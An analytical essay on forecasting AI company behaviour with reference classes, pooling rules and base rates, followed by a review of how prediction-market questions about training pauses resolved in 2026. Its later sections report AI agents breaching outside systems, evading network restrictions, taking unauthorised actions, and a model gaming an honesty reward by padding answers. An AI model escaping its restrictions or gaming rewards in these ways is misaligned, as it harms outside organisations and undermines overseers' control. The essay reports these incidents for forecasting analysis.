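If we use a model score to decide whether to combine two reference classes, a change at one firm can more than triple the forecast. Suppose 10 of 100 ordinary firms took some action last year, as did 3 of 8 firms that closely resemble AI companies. On the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better, a model with one rate for all 108 firms scores 81.4, and a model with separate rates of 10% and 37.5% scores 79.6. We therefore treat the eight firms as their own class and forecast 37.5% for an AI company. If only two of the eight had taken the action, the one-rate model would score better, 77.3 against 78.0, so we would combine all the firms and forecast 11%.

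One event will often matter this much for AI companies because only a handful of cases exist, whereas it rarely would among thousands. Cheng also concedes that these formulas only rank the classes somebody has proposed, because nobody knows how to find the best class of all. That is enough for a court, which only has to decide between two parties' proposals, but a forecaster working alone may overlook a class and has no opponent to propose it.

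Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied that Cheng's approach is workable but that a simpler one fits the problem better. Franklin argues that the right class is the set of cases that share every relevant feature with the new one, where a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome. In one American case, a judge had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The judge used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on a bridge, but there was no reason to think that his job affected how much he carried.

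A forecaster should narrow a reference class only by features that matter. This improves on Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. She can also drop a feature that repeats another. If nearly all founder-led firms in her data are also young, she may learn little from using both features.

Franklin's method works if enough cases share all the relevant features. In one of his examples, a video shows 18 of 20 cars running a red light, which suggests a 90% chance that the defendant's car did too. Even with 20 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 68% to 99%.

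There is too little data on AI companies to show which features matter or to fill a reference class with companies that share them. Suppose that control by a foundation halves the yearly chance of a forced departure from 4% to 2%. A researcher would need about 1,100 company-years of data on each kind of firm to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had roughly 30 between them. The forecaster therefore has to decide from general knowledge which features matter. Franklin allows this but wants experts to challenge such judgements. A forecaster who then looks for firms that are founder-led, answer to a trust and have tens of billions of dollars in revenue may find only Anthropic.

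The forecaster is left with wider classes that each share some of the features. Franklin illustrates the difficulty with an old puzzle about Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin says the problem of combining the two figures "unfortunately is unsolved". When the figures conflict this badly, the forecaster may just have to argue about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to a person's wealth.

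A third method builds a separate reference class for each case from its nearest neighbours. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) did this in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, using the American company data that Theising used again in 2024. They picked one characteristic, such as a firm's operating margin (the share of sales left after operating costs), and found the past observations of firms with the closest values. They used the spread of those firms' later growth as the forecast. If such forecasts are sound, actual growth should land in the bottom tenth of the spread about a tenth of the time, in the bottom fifth about a fifth of the time, and so on.

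They tested 27 characteristics for grouping firms on years not used to make the forecast. The best was the change in a firm's operating margin over several past years. For growth one year ahead, forecasts based on the six-year change missed nine checkpoints in the distribution by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. Grouping firms by industry, which is common practice, did worst at horizons of one, three and five years. So the first class that comes to mind may not be the best, and a forecaster with enough data should test it against others.

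However, their test checks whether a class's spread has the right shape and gives no credit for a narrow spread. A class containing every firm could therefore do fairly well, although it would give the same forecast for Amazon as for a firm about to go bankrupt. The method also needs an enormous record. Each of their tests used between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts, whereas the five American frontier companies have loosened a safety framework six times. Anthropic is too young even to have a six-year change in its margin.

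### Weighting cases by similarity

Instead of drawing a boundary around a class, a forecaster can use many past cases and count the closer ones for more. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, describe a version called similarity-based forecasting. Several people rate how similar each past case is to the new one, and a simple formula turns the ratings into a forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the natural formula is

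p = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where s is a case's similarity rating and y is 1 if the event happened in that case and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a company will back down over a product that its staff oppose. She has four past disputes, with similarity ratings of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the company backed down only in the dispute rated 8. Weighting each dispute by its rating gives 8/20, or 40%, while a plain count gives 25%. But nobody has established that a case rated 8 deserves twice the weight of a case rated 4. If she squares the ratings first, which is no less reasonable, the answer becomes 64/120, or 53%.

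Courtney and colleagues recommend reasoning from cases when decision makers can't model what causes success. McDonald's can predict a new American restaurant's sales from local traffic, demographics and competitors. It has no such model for the public backlash over obesity, so it might study how tobacco, gambling and firearms companies responded to similar pressure. Forecasting what an AI company will do is much more like the obesity problem.

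There is some evidence that the method works. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that similarity-based forecasts of film revenue beat regression models. In a separate study of private-equity investments, they found that a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies the decision maker knew well. Many people use even fewer analogies. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a film studio admits to using one comparable film for a typical revenue forecast, and never more than two.

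The formula assumes that the raters judge similarity in the things that drive the outcome. It fails if they rely on surface features, or if they know how each case ended and give higher ratings to cases that support the forecast they prefer. A forecaster can reduce the second problem by having someone else rate case descriptions that leave out the outcomes.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested a related method on decisions in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each. The experts listed as many analogies as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched how it ended to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-rated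 analogy as the forecast.

These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement and the 28% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Years of experience in conflict management did not improve accuracy.

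Two of the eight conflicts produced about three quarters of the average gain, so a different eight might give quite a different result. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who couldn't think of an analogy as unaided. Counting them this way probably didn't inflate the gain, since they were right slightly more often than the other unaided experts.

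They also tried adding up the similarity ratings behind each outcome and choosing the outcome with the highest total, which was right only 39% of the time. This test scored single guesses, but a forecaster of AI companies usually wants a probability, so the result may not count against weighting for her purposes. The closest analogy may be the best guide to what will happen, but she can't tell from it how confident to be. If she gave its outcome a probability of 100% and was right 46% of the time, her average Brier score would be 0.54. If she gave it 46% each time, her score would be 0.25, and lower is better.

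### Averaging the rates

Often the forecaster has a rate for each class but can't rate every case. She can then give each class a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and pool the rates. Take three classes with invented rates of 5%, 20% and 60%, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The simplest rule averages the probabilities:

0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 20.5%

The main alternative averages the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The three rates have log-odds of −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, and their weighted average is −1.81. Converting back gives odds of 0.164 and a probability of 0.164/1.164, or 14.1%. With the same inputs, one method's answer is almost 50% higher than the other's.

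The rules differ most when one rate is near zero. In log-odds, a drop from 1% to 0.1% is as large as a drop from 50% to 9%.

| Rule | Rates of 5%, 20% and 60% | Rates of 0.1%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 20.5% | 18% |
| Average the log-odds | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one class is the right one to use and each class is weighted by its chance of being that class. But one high rate limits how low the forecast can go. If a class with a 60% rate has a weight of 0.2, the forecast can't fall below 12%, even if every other class has a rate of zero. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when the rates are rough estimates of the same underlying probability, though a single rate of zero makes the forecast zero, whatever the other rates are.

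For classes with a few dozen cases each, averaging the probabilities seems safer. It takes thousands of cases to establish a rate of 0.1%, and an event may be absent from a small class just by luck.

Both rules also give an answer between the lowest and highest rates, but the true chance can lie outside that range. Suppose boards force out 4% of all chief executives in a year, 8% of those at firms under investigation and 12% of those at firms whose share price has halved. If the two problems contribute independently, their effects on the odds multiply, and a chief executive whose firm has both has about a 22% chance of being forced out. Averaging the rates for the two problems would give a figure between 8% and 12%. Averaging suits classes that are competing descriptions of a company, but not classes that are separate reasons to expect the same outcome.

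Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* shows how much the pooling rule can matter in practice. It collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction. People dispute whether any reference class can inform that question, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for forecasts of company conduct.

One set of estimates covers how many species die out when a much more capable species appears. Humans are the obvious example, and 67% of large-animal genera disappeared soon after people arrived. Other great apes and primates are fairly intelligent but have not caused extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by the number of ape or primate species or genera. The set includes invasive mammals too, and plant-eating ones had an estimated effect of zero on bird extinctions.

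Over fifty years, the estimates in this set range from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff computed from the odds, is 0.524%. Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, so these are the two rules from the invented example, and here their results differ by a factor of nearly 13. Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate, because otherwise the geometric mean would have been zero.

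Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of the other results contain errors. For example, the mean given for AI's forecast share of the economy is 30.5%, but the lowest estimate in that set is 34.3%. A mean must lie between the lowest and highest estimates, which is easy to check for any pooled forecast.

### Letting a few close cases move a broad rate

Partial pooling moves the estimated rate for a small class toward the rate for a broader class, and moves it further when the small class has fewer cases. This avoids the sudden jumps that come from choosing one class or the other.

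The derivation is short. Call the unknown rate in the small class θ. Before looking at the small class, the forecaster describes her uncertainty about θ with a beta distribution, a curve whose height at each value of θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The mean of this curve is a/(a + b). If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing k events in n cases is proportional to

θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k)

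Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, says to multiply the two. The exponents add, so the result is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In effect, the forecaster starts with *a* + *b* imaginary cases, with the event happening in *a* of them, and adds the real cases. Suppose the broad class has a mean of 10% and she treats it as worth 20 cases, so that *a* is 2 and *b* is 18. If the event happened in 3 of 8 closer cases, her estimate is (2 + 3)/(20 + 8) = 5/28, or 17.9%. If it had happened in only 2 of them, her estimate would be 4/28, or 14.3%. Under the Akaike criterion, the same change in similar data moved the forecast from 37.5% to 11%.

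The difficult choice is how many cases the broad class is worth. This is not the number of cases in it. Exechange's data on chief executives cover 27,000 company-years, and if a forecaster counted them all, nothing that AI companies did in her lifetime could noticeably change her estimate. The right number depends on how much the true rate varies from one kind of firm to another. If the rates of different groups have a mean of m and a standard deviation of d, the broad class is worth

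m(1 − m)/d² − 1

cases. With a mean of 10%, a value of 20 cases corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

| Typical variation between groups | Broad class is worth | Estimate after 3 events in 8 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 cases | 12.1% |
| 6.5 points | 20 cases | 17.9% |
| 15 points | 3 cases | 30% |

A forecaster can estimate this variation by splitting the broad class into industries or types of ownership and comparing their rates, after allowing for differences due to chance. If she can't estimate it, she should try several values. The method also assumes that the closer cases are independent, but AI companies influence one another, so she should reduce k and n by the same factor.

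### Events that have never happened

A plain count gives a rate of zero for anything that hasn't happened yet, which is rarely a sensible forecast. Two old formulas avoid this. Laplace's rule estimates the rate as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

and the Jeffreys estimate is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Suppose no governing body has publicly blocked a model release in 20 company-years. Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or 4.5% a year, and the Jeffreys estimate gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

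Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate are both special cases of the beta formula. Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1, which means starting at 50% and giving that the weight of two cases. The Jeffreys estimate also starts at 50% but gives it the weight of one case. Few people would start at 50% for something as drastic as a blocked release. If a broader class is at all informative, its rate is a better starting point. For example, if the broad rate is 2% and has the weight of 20 cases, the estimate after 20 company-years without an event is 0.4/40, or 1%.

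The answer can also depend on the unit of counting. Switching from years to months makes little difference. Over 240 company-months, Laplace's rule gives 1/242 a month, or about 4.8% over a year. But the forecaster might count releases instead, because each one gives the governing body a chance to object. If the companies made 100 releases in those 20 company-years, the rule gives 1/102 for each release. A company that plans 25 releases next year then has a 22% chance of at least one being blocked, compared with 4.5% when the forecaster counts years.

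Each unit implies a view about where the risk comes from. Counting years makes sense if a governing body blocks a release only when something changes at the top of the company, and counting releases makes sense if every model carries its own risk. She might instead count only the occasions when a governing body had a serious reason to object. If there were two and neither led to a block, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/4 for the next one, but nearly all of that estimate comes from the rule's prior.

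Freitas-Groff ran into the same problem when estimating how often a threatening invention causes human extinction, which has never happened. The estimates used the Jeffreys prior and counted inventions both individually and by category. They ranged from 0.61% to 6.33%, even though the historical record was the same. When the count is zero, a forecaster should publish her prior and what she counted as one case along with the result.

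### Classes that overlap

Most S&P 500 companies are also among the 3,000 largest American listed firms, so a forecaster who averages the rates of forced departure in the two groups counts the biggest companies twice. The White House commitments and the Seoul commitments also share many signatories, so together they provide less evidence than two separate groups of companies would.

Suppose two classes that contain almost the same cases both give 60%, and an unrelated class gives 10%. Weighting all three equally gives 43%, while having the two overlapping classes share one weight gives 35%. Freitas-Groff takes the second approach, cutting the weights of largely redundant classes in proportion. If the forecaster has the underlying cases, sorting them into groups that don't overlap is cleaner. In partial pooling, she should remove the closer cases from the broad class before calculating its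 rate.

Forecasters can count the same consideration twice without noticing. For example, they might choose listed firms as a reference class because those firms' directors face pressure from shareholders, then raise the estimate because Anthropic's directors do too. The base rate already reflects the usual amount of that pressure, so only more pressure than is typical for a listed firm justifies a higher estimate.

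### Adjusting the result

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a procedure called model combination and adjustment. The forecaster combines several outside views, weighted by how relevant each seems, then adjusts the result for anything specific she knows that they leave out. In Muehlhauser's example, a visitor to San Francisco combines online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food to choose a Thai restaurant. Then someone offers the visitor a taste of a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of the outside views accounted for the fruit, so the visitor should now expect to enjoy the meal less.

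Muehlhauser preferred "combination" to "averaging" because some kinds of averaging assume that exactly one model is correct. Every reference class for an AI company is partly wrong, and a mixture may describe the company better than any single class.

Odds are convenient for the adjustment. Suppose the pooled estimate that a board will remove its chief executive is 14.1%, which is odds of 0.164. The forecaster then learns that the directors have hired outside lawyers to investigate the chief executive. If she thinks directors are three times as likely to do this in a year that ends in a removal as in one that does not, she multiplies the odds by three and gets odds of 0.49, or a probability of 33%. Writing the multiplier down lets other people challenge it.

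There is some evidence against adjusting freely. Green and Armstrong asked experts to list analogies and then make their own prediction. In the 22 cases where the expert went against the analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests adjusting only for something as specific as the lawyers or the fruit, and not just because the case feels different.

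### When to report a range

A scored forecast or a bet needs one number, but an adviser can often be more useful by also giving a range, especially if the classes disagree and the weights are largely guesswork. Freitas-Groff reports that different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. A single figure from the middle of that range would hide how much the estimate depends on the method.

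The forecaster should say what kind of uncertainty a range covers. After 3 events in 8 cases, the partial pooling estimate of 17.9% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 34%. That interval reflects the small number of cases and will shrink as more arrive. It doesn't cover uncertainty about whether she chose the right broad class, which more cases from the same class won't resolve. She can show this second uncertainty by repeating the calculation with another class or different weights.

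The range of estimates matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose a customer will sign up a second AI supplier if the chance of losing access to the first is above 30%. If every reasonable method gives between 14% and 21%, the customer won't add a supplier, whichever method the forecaster uses. If the threshold is 17%, the decision depends on whether the forecaster averaged probabilities or log-odds, and she should tell the customer so.

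### Finding the source of a disagreement

Two forecasters who disagree can usually find out why in a few minutes by exchanging their reference classes, base rates and weights. They can argue for a long time without learning this if they publish only their final numbers.

The forecaster who reached 20.5% from rates of 5%, 20% and 60% has a colleague who reached 35.5%. The colleague weighted the classes 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and found a rate of 70% in the last one. If the forecaster adopts her colleague's weights but keeps her own rates, she gets 31.5%. So about 11 of the 15 percentage points between them come from the weights and the other 4 from the disputed rate. Changing the rate first would give a somewhat different split, but the weights would still account for most of the difference.

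Forecasters who disagree about counts can settle the dispute by going through the cases together. One of them may have missed some, or included a few that belong elsewhere. If they agree on the cases but not on which ones count as the event, the dispute is about definitions, and they should go back to the wording of the question. This could easily happen with a word like "weaken".

Disputes about weights are the hardest to resolve because there is rarely enough data to test them, but two forecasters can still compare what their weights imply. One who gives most of the weight to listed firms expects a company's board to respond mainly to its shareholders, while one who favors foundation-owned firms expects the foundation to matter more. They can then look for an upcoming decision on which the shareholders and the foundation want different things, and each write down a forecast.

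## How past forecasts of AI company conduct turned out

Since at least 2023, forecasters have publicly predicted what AI companies will do, and enough of their questions have closed to check a few of the predictions. For almost three years, forecasters gave training pauses low probabilities, and no company announced one. Then two companies paused training in the summer of 2026.

### Three questions about a pause

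The narrowest question was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which opened in March 2024. It would resolve yes if one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The site's "Community Prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, was 5% when 82 people had forecast, 2.5% when 85 had, and 0.1% by about October 2025. No company announced such a pause.

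Some of that fall happened because less time was left for a pause. If 5% was right for the whole 22 months the question was open, the same monthly risk leaves about 0.6% for the last two and a half months. The community's forecast fell well below that, so its members had also come to think a pause less likely in any given month. The change hardly affected their scores, because when the answer is no, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001.

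An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause training any model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It covered a broader range of training than the later question but counted only pauses made for that reason. The answer was no for all three companies.

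The exchange Kalshi opened the broadest question in December 2024. It runs to the end of 2026 and adds xAI to the other three companies. The full contract, *AIPAUSE*, pays out if any of the four pauses development or training on any model, "or any other AI research", for safety reasons. It lists the companies' own releases and The New York Times as sources, but the summary shown to traders lists only the Times. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* therefore describes the market as effectively a bet on whether the Times will publish a certain kind of article. In January 2026 one trader called the question weird because companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns".

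Kalshi evidently didn't count ordinary delays, since its market stayed open in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed a model it planned to let anyone download, saying it needed to run more safety tests. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* has an undated price of 13%. Few people had bet at either price, and ClearMarket reported four dollars of trading in the previous 24 hours.

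### What the companies halted

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes several halts that followed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart.

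OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a good deal of work on Astra, an upcoming model, were still on hold on 18 August. The company attributed this to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It did not say that it had stopped pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, accordingly wrote that it had paused "some aspects" of training.

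Anthropic's disclosure came on 31 August. A month earlier, it had reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests because an outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connected. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the higher-risk environments (the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning) for unreleased models "for several weeks". Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for review.

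Journalists summarised this in ways that would matter to someone judging a forecast. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) stays close to the company's account. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) limits the pause to "some" training, but Nolan writes that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, which is more than the company said it had done.

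OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. According to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, an agent training on search tasks got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, a human reviewer looked at it three minutes later, and the company ended the task two and a half hours after that. The wider pause began several days later and covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the newest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the decision came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents behaving unexpectedly on federal websites.

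BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted about six days. It attributes the pause to the agent that got online, whereas the Associated Press emphasised the government websites. Either would count as a safety reason. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The three pauses fit the three questions to different degrees. Both Metaculus questions had closed by then, so the last two columns are hypothetical.

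| Pause | Kalshi: any model or AI research, for safety | Metaculus 2023: any model, over dangerous capabilities | Metaculus 2024: all runs above a certain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in August | Yes | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Anthropic, disclosed in August | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| OpenAI, September | Yes | Doubtful | Arguable |

OpenAI's August pause meets the 2023 wording only because the company mentioned Astra's abilities as well as the incident. Its September pause comes closest to the 2024 wording because the newest models may well have included every large run, though OpenAI did not give a size. Metaculus' 0.1% and Kalshi's 10% were forecasts of different events, so the first was not evidence that the second was far too high.

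Kalshi's market should settle as yes under its wording, provided Kalshi's staff accept the companies' statements or the Times reported them. Counting it as a yes on that basis, rather than using Kalshi's own ruling, gives the June price of 10% a Brier score of 0.81.

### What counting would have given in June

A forecaster who knew nothing about the companies' plans could have got close to the market price by counting. From early 2023 to June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had together had about 14 company-years without a publicly known training pause. Laplace's rule turns this into a rate of 1/16, or 6.3% per company-year, and the Jeffreys estimate gives 0.5/15, or 3.3%. Seven months of 2026 remained, which is 2.33 company-years for four companies. The chance of at least one pause was therefore

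1 − (1 − 0.0625)^2.33 = 14%

on the first rate and

1 − (1 − 0.0333)^2.33 = 8%

on the second.

| Forecast in early June 2026 | Probability | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys estimate | 8% | 0.85 |
| Kalshi's price | 10% | 0.81 |
| Laplace's rule | 14% | 0.74 |

The traders seem to have added little information beyond the fact that no company had announced a pause. All three scores are terrible, but that doesn't show the forecasts were bad. If someone gives 10% to each of ten independent events and one happens, she scores 0.81 on that one but averages 0.09 over the ten, which is the best anyone could expect with events of that kind.

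Adjusting the forecast for the news at the time would probably have made it worse. By early June, the four leading companies that had pledged to pause at a danger threshold had weakened or dropped the pledge. A sensible forecaster might have lowered the forecast below 10% because of this. Yet Anthropic paused part of its training about six months after it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. That promise was open-ended, whereas the 2026 pauses lasted days or weeks and most other work continued. The weakened pledges were evidence about long halts, but forecasters could easily have applied them to short ones.

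The count of zero may also have been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions in the same August post. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to win a reward for honesty. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. New environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of the environments.

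Neither of these is clearly a training pause. The February episode repeated some training, and the April freeze stopped people from changing the environments but may not have stopped the runs. But the freeze was arguably a pause in "any other AI research", and if so, the event Kalshi's traders were betting on had already happened when they priced it at 10%. Counting the freeze as one event in 14 company-years would have raised the June forecast to 27% by Laplace's rule, or 22% by the Jeffreys estimate.

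A forecaster can't use events that nobody has disclosed, but she can allow for them, because a company may reveal an old pause before the question closes, as Anthropic did. If the question resolves on public evidence, she is estimating the chance that the public learns of a pause before it closes, no matter when the pause took place.

### Starting from an incident

All three pauses followed incidents in which a company's models had reached systems they weren't supposed to touch. In that respect they are more like Uber's halt after a fatal crash than like the biologists' moratoria, which came before anyone was hurt. In 2026 models got into other organisations' systems during training and testing. Before that, halts after accidents had looked like a poor guide to training pauses, because a model in training normally can't harm outsiders.

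A class of companies that have just had a serious incident would have helped somewhat in June and much more in August. In June the forecaster would have needed three estimates. Suppose she gave a 30% chance of a serious incident by December, a 50% chance that a pause would follow one, and a 5% chance of a pause without one:

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%

That improves her Brier score only to 0.66. Even if she had been certain that an incident was coming, she would have said 50%. But once the attack on Hugging Face was public, she forecast 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

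These inputs are invented, and it is easy to choose flattering ones after the fact. The 50% is especially suspect. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* referred to a string of cyber incidents that every major AI lab had reported. If that means all five American frontier companies, the rate is 40%, because only two of them have disclosed a training pause. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If we count incidents instead of companies, and treat each organisation notified as a separate incident, OpenAI's two pauses give a rate of less than 2%.

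Hindsight can affect which incidents a forecaster judges "serious", because an incident looks more serious once a company has stopped work over it. The forecaster could instead count every case in which a company confirms that its model entered another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not work stopped afterwards. Cases that a company confirms in the same announcement would count as one incident.

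We can check how predictable the pauses were by looking at what well-informed people believed in mid-August. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios contrasted the two companies. Anthropic later said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause was probably under way while reporters were describing Anthropic as the company that saw no need for one. Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but a forecaster who relied on the first would have given a low probability to a pause that was probably already happening.

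The incidents may not have been the only cause of the pauses either. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it for the pauses. The signatories asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. They did not ask their employers to stop, but managers could see how many of their staff were worried. The letter, the incidents and the evidence about Astra all came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects. Someone who builds a reference class from the incidents alone may wrongly expect a pause after the next one if the other pressures are missing.

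24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports a price from 10 October on Polymarket, another prediction market. If the chance stayed at 40% for every three-week period, Anthropic would pause almost nine times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed three training pauses between them in about 1.55 company-years of 2026, a rate that gives each company about a 10% chance of starting a pause within three weeks. The traders may have had specific news, or they may have reacted too strongly to recent events, and one outcome would not show which.

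The article adds that a pause "of any duration" would hit the supply of chips and power first. The pauses of 2026 are weak support for that claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept serving customers and spent part of the time running models to test their own defences.

Small pauses may soon be too common to forecast in this way. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if its monitors raise a highest-priority alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each such pause could count as a pause in AI research under Kalshi's wording. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies should slow down in predictable and verifiable ways instead of through ad hoc decisions. That would also help forecasters. Until it happens, a usable question needs to set a minimum length for the pause and a minimum share of the company's training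 that it affects.

### The 2023 questions on company practices

The question about pausing over dangerous capabilities belonged to a series that opened on Metaculus on 30 September 2023. Each question was about whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would adopt a particular safety practice before 2025. The series included jleibowich and will_aldred's *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (2023) and Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* (2023).

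| By the end of 2024 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused a model over dangerous capabilities | No | No | No |
| Created a board risk committee | No | No | Yes |
| Practised an emergency response plan | No | No | No |

OpenAI's board had formed a safety and security committee in May 2024, so one of the nine questions resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 10% every time would have had an average Brier score of 0.099 (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for answering 0% and 0.25 for answering 50%. On these questions, it was better to treat a company's adoption of a particular new practice within 15 months as unlikely but possible.

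As with the White House commitments, some of these answers partly measure disclosure, since a company could rehearse for an emergency and tell nobody.

It is harder to find out how well the forecasters did. Metaculus lists related questions beside each result, and their percentages are easy to mistake for forecasts of the closed question. For instance, the 0.1% beside the result on dangerous capabilities is for the question about pausing all large runs before 2026.

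For the emergency plans, Metaculus does publish a "community peer score" of 5.5. A peer score compares the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the true outcome with the logarithms of the probabilities that others gave:

peer score = 100 × average of (ln p − ln q)

Here p is her probability for what happened and q is another forecaster's. A score of 5.5 means that the community median's probability for the right answer was about 1.06 times the geometric mean of individual forecasters' probabilities. The median could have been 95% when that mean was 90%, or 53% when it was 50%. The score shows that pooling helped a little, as it usually does, but not whether the forecast was good.

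Wording also mattered in Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which asked whether the labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to hold back models that were too risky. Neither Metaculus nor its users seem to have thought that promise qualified, because the question was still open late in 2025, with the community forecast at 0.5%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the Seoul promise in 2023, and bet on this question accordingly, would have scored badly because they read the wording too broadly.

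### How many questions it would take

Suppose one forecaster always answers 10% to questions like Kalshi's, another always answers 30%, and 10% is right. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.04 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.12. The expected gap therefore becomes statistically significant at the 95% level only after about 35 independent questions. Distinguishing the market's 10% from the 14% given by Laplace's rule would take more than 800.

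The available questions are far fewer and not independent. The nine answers in the Metaculus series come from three companies, which influence one another. The two August disclosures are closer to one event than two, because OpenAI's report of its own incident prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in July.

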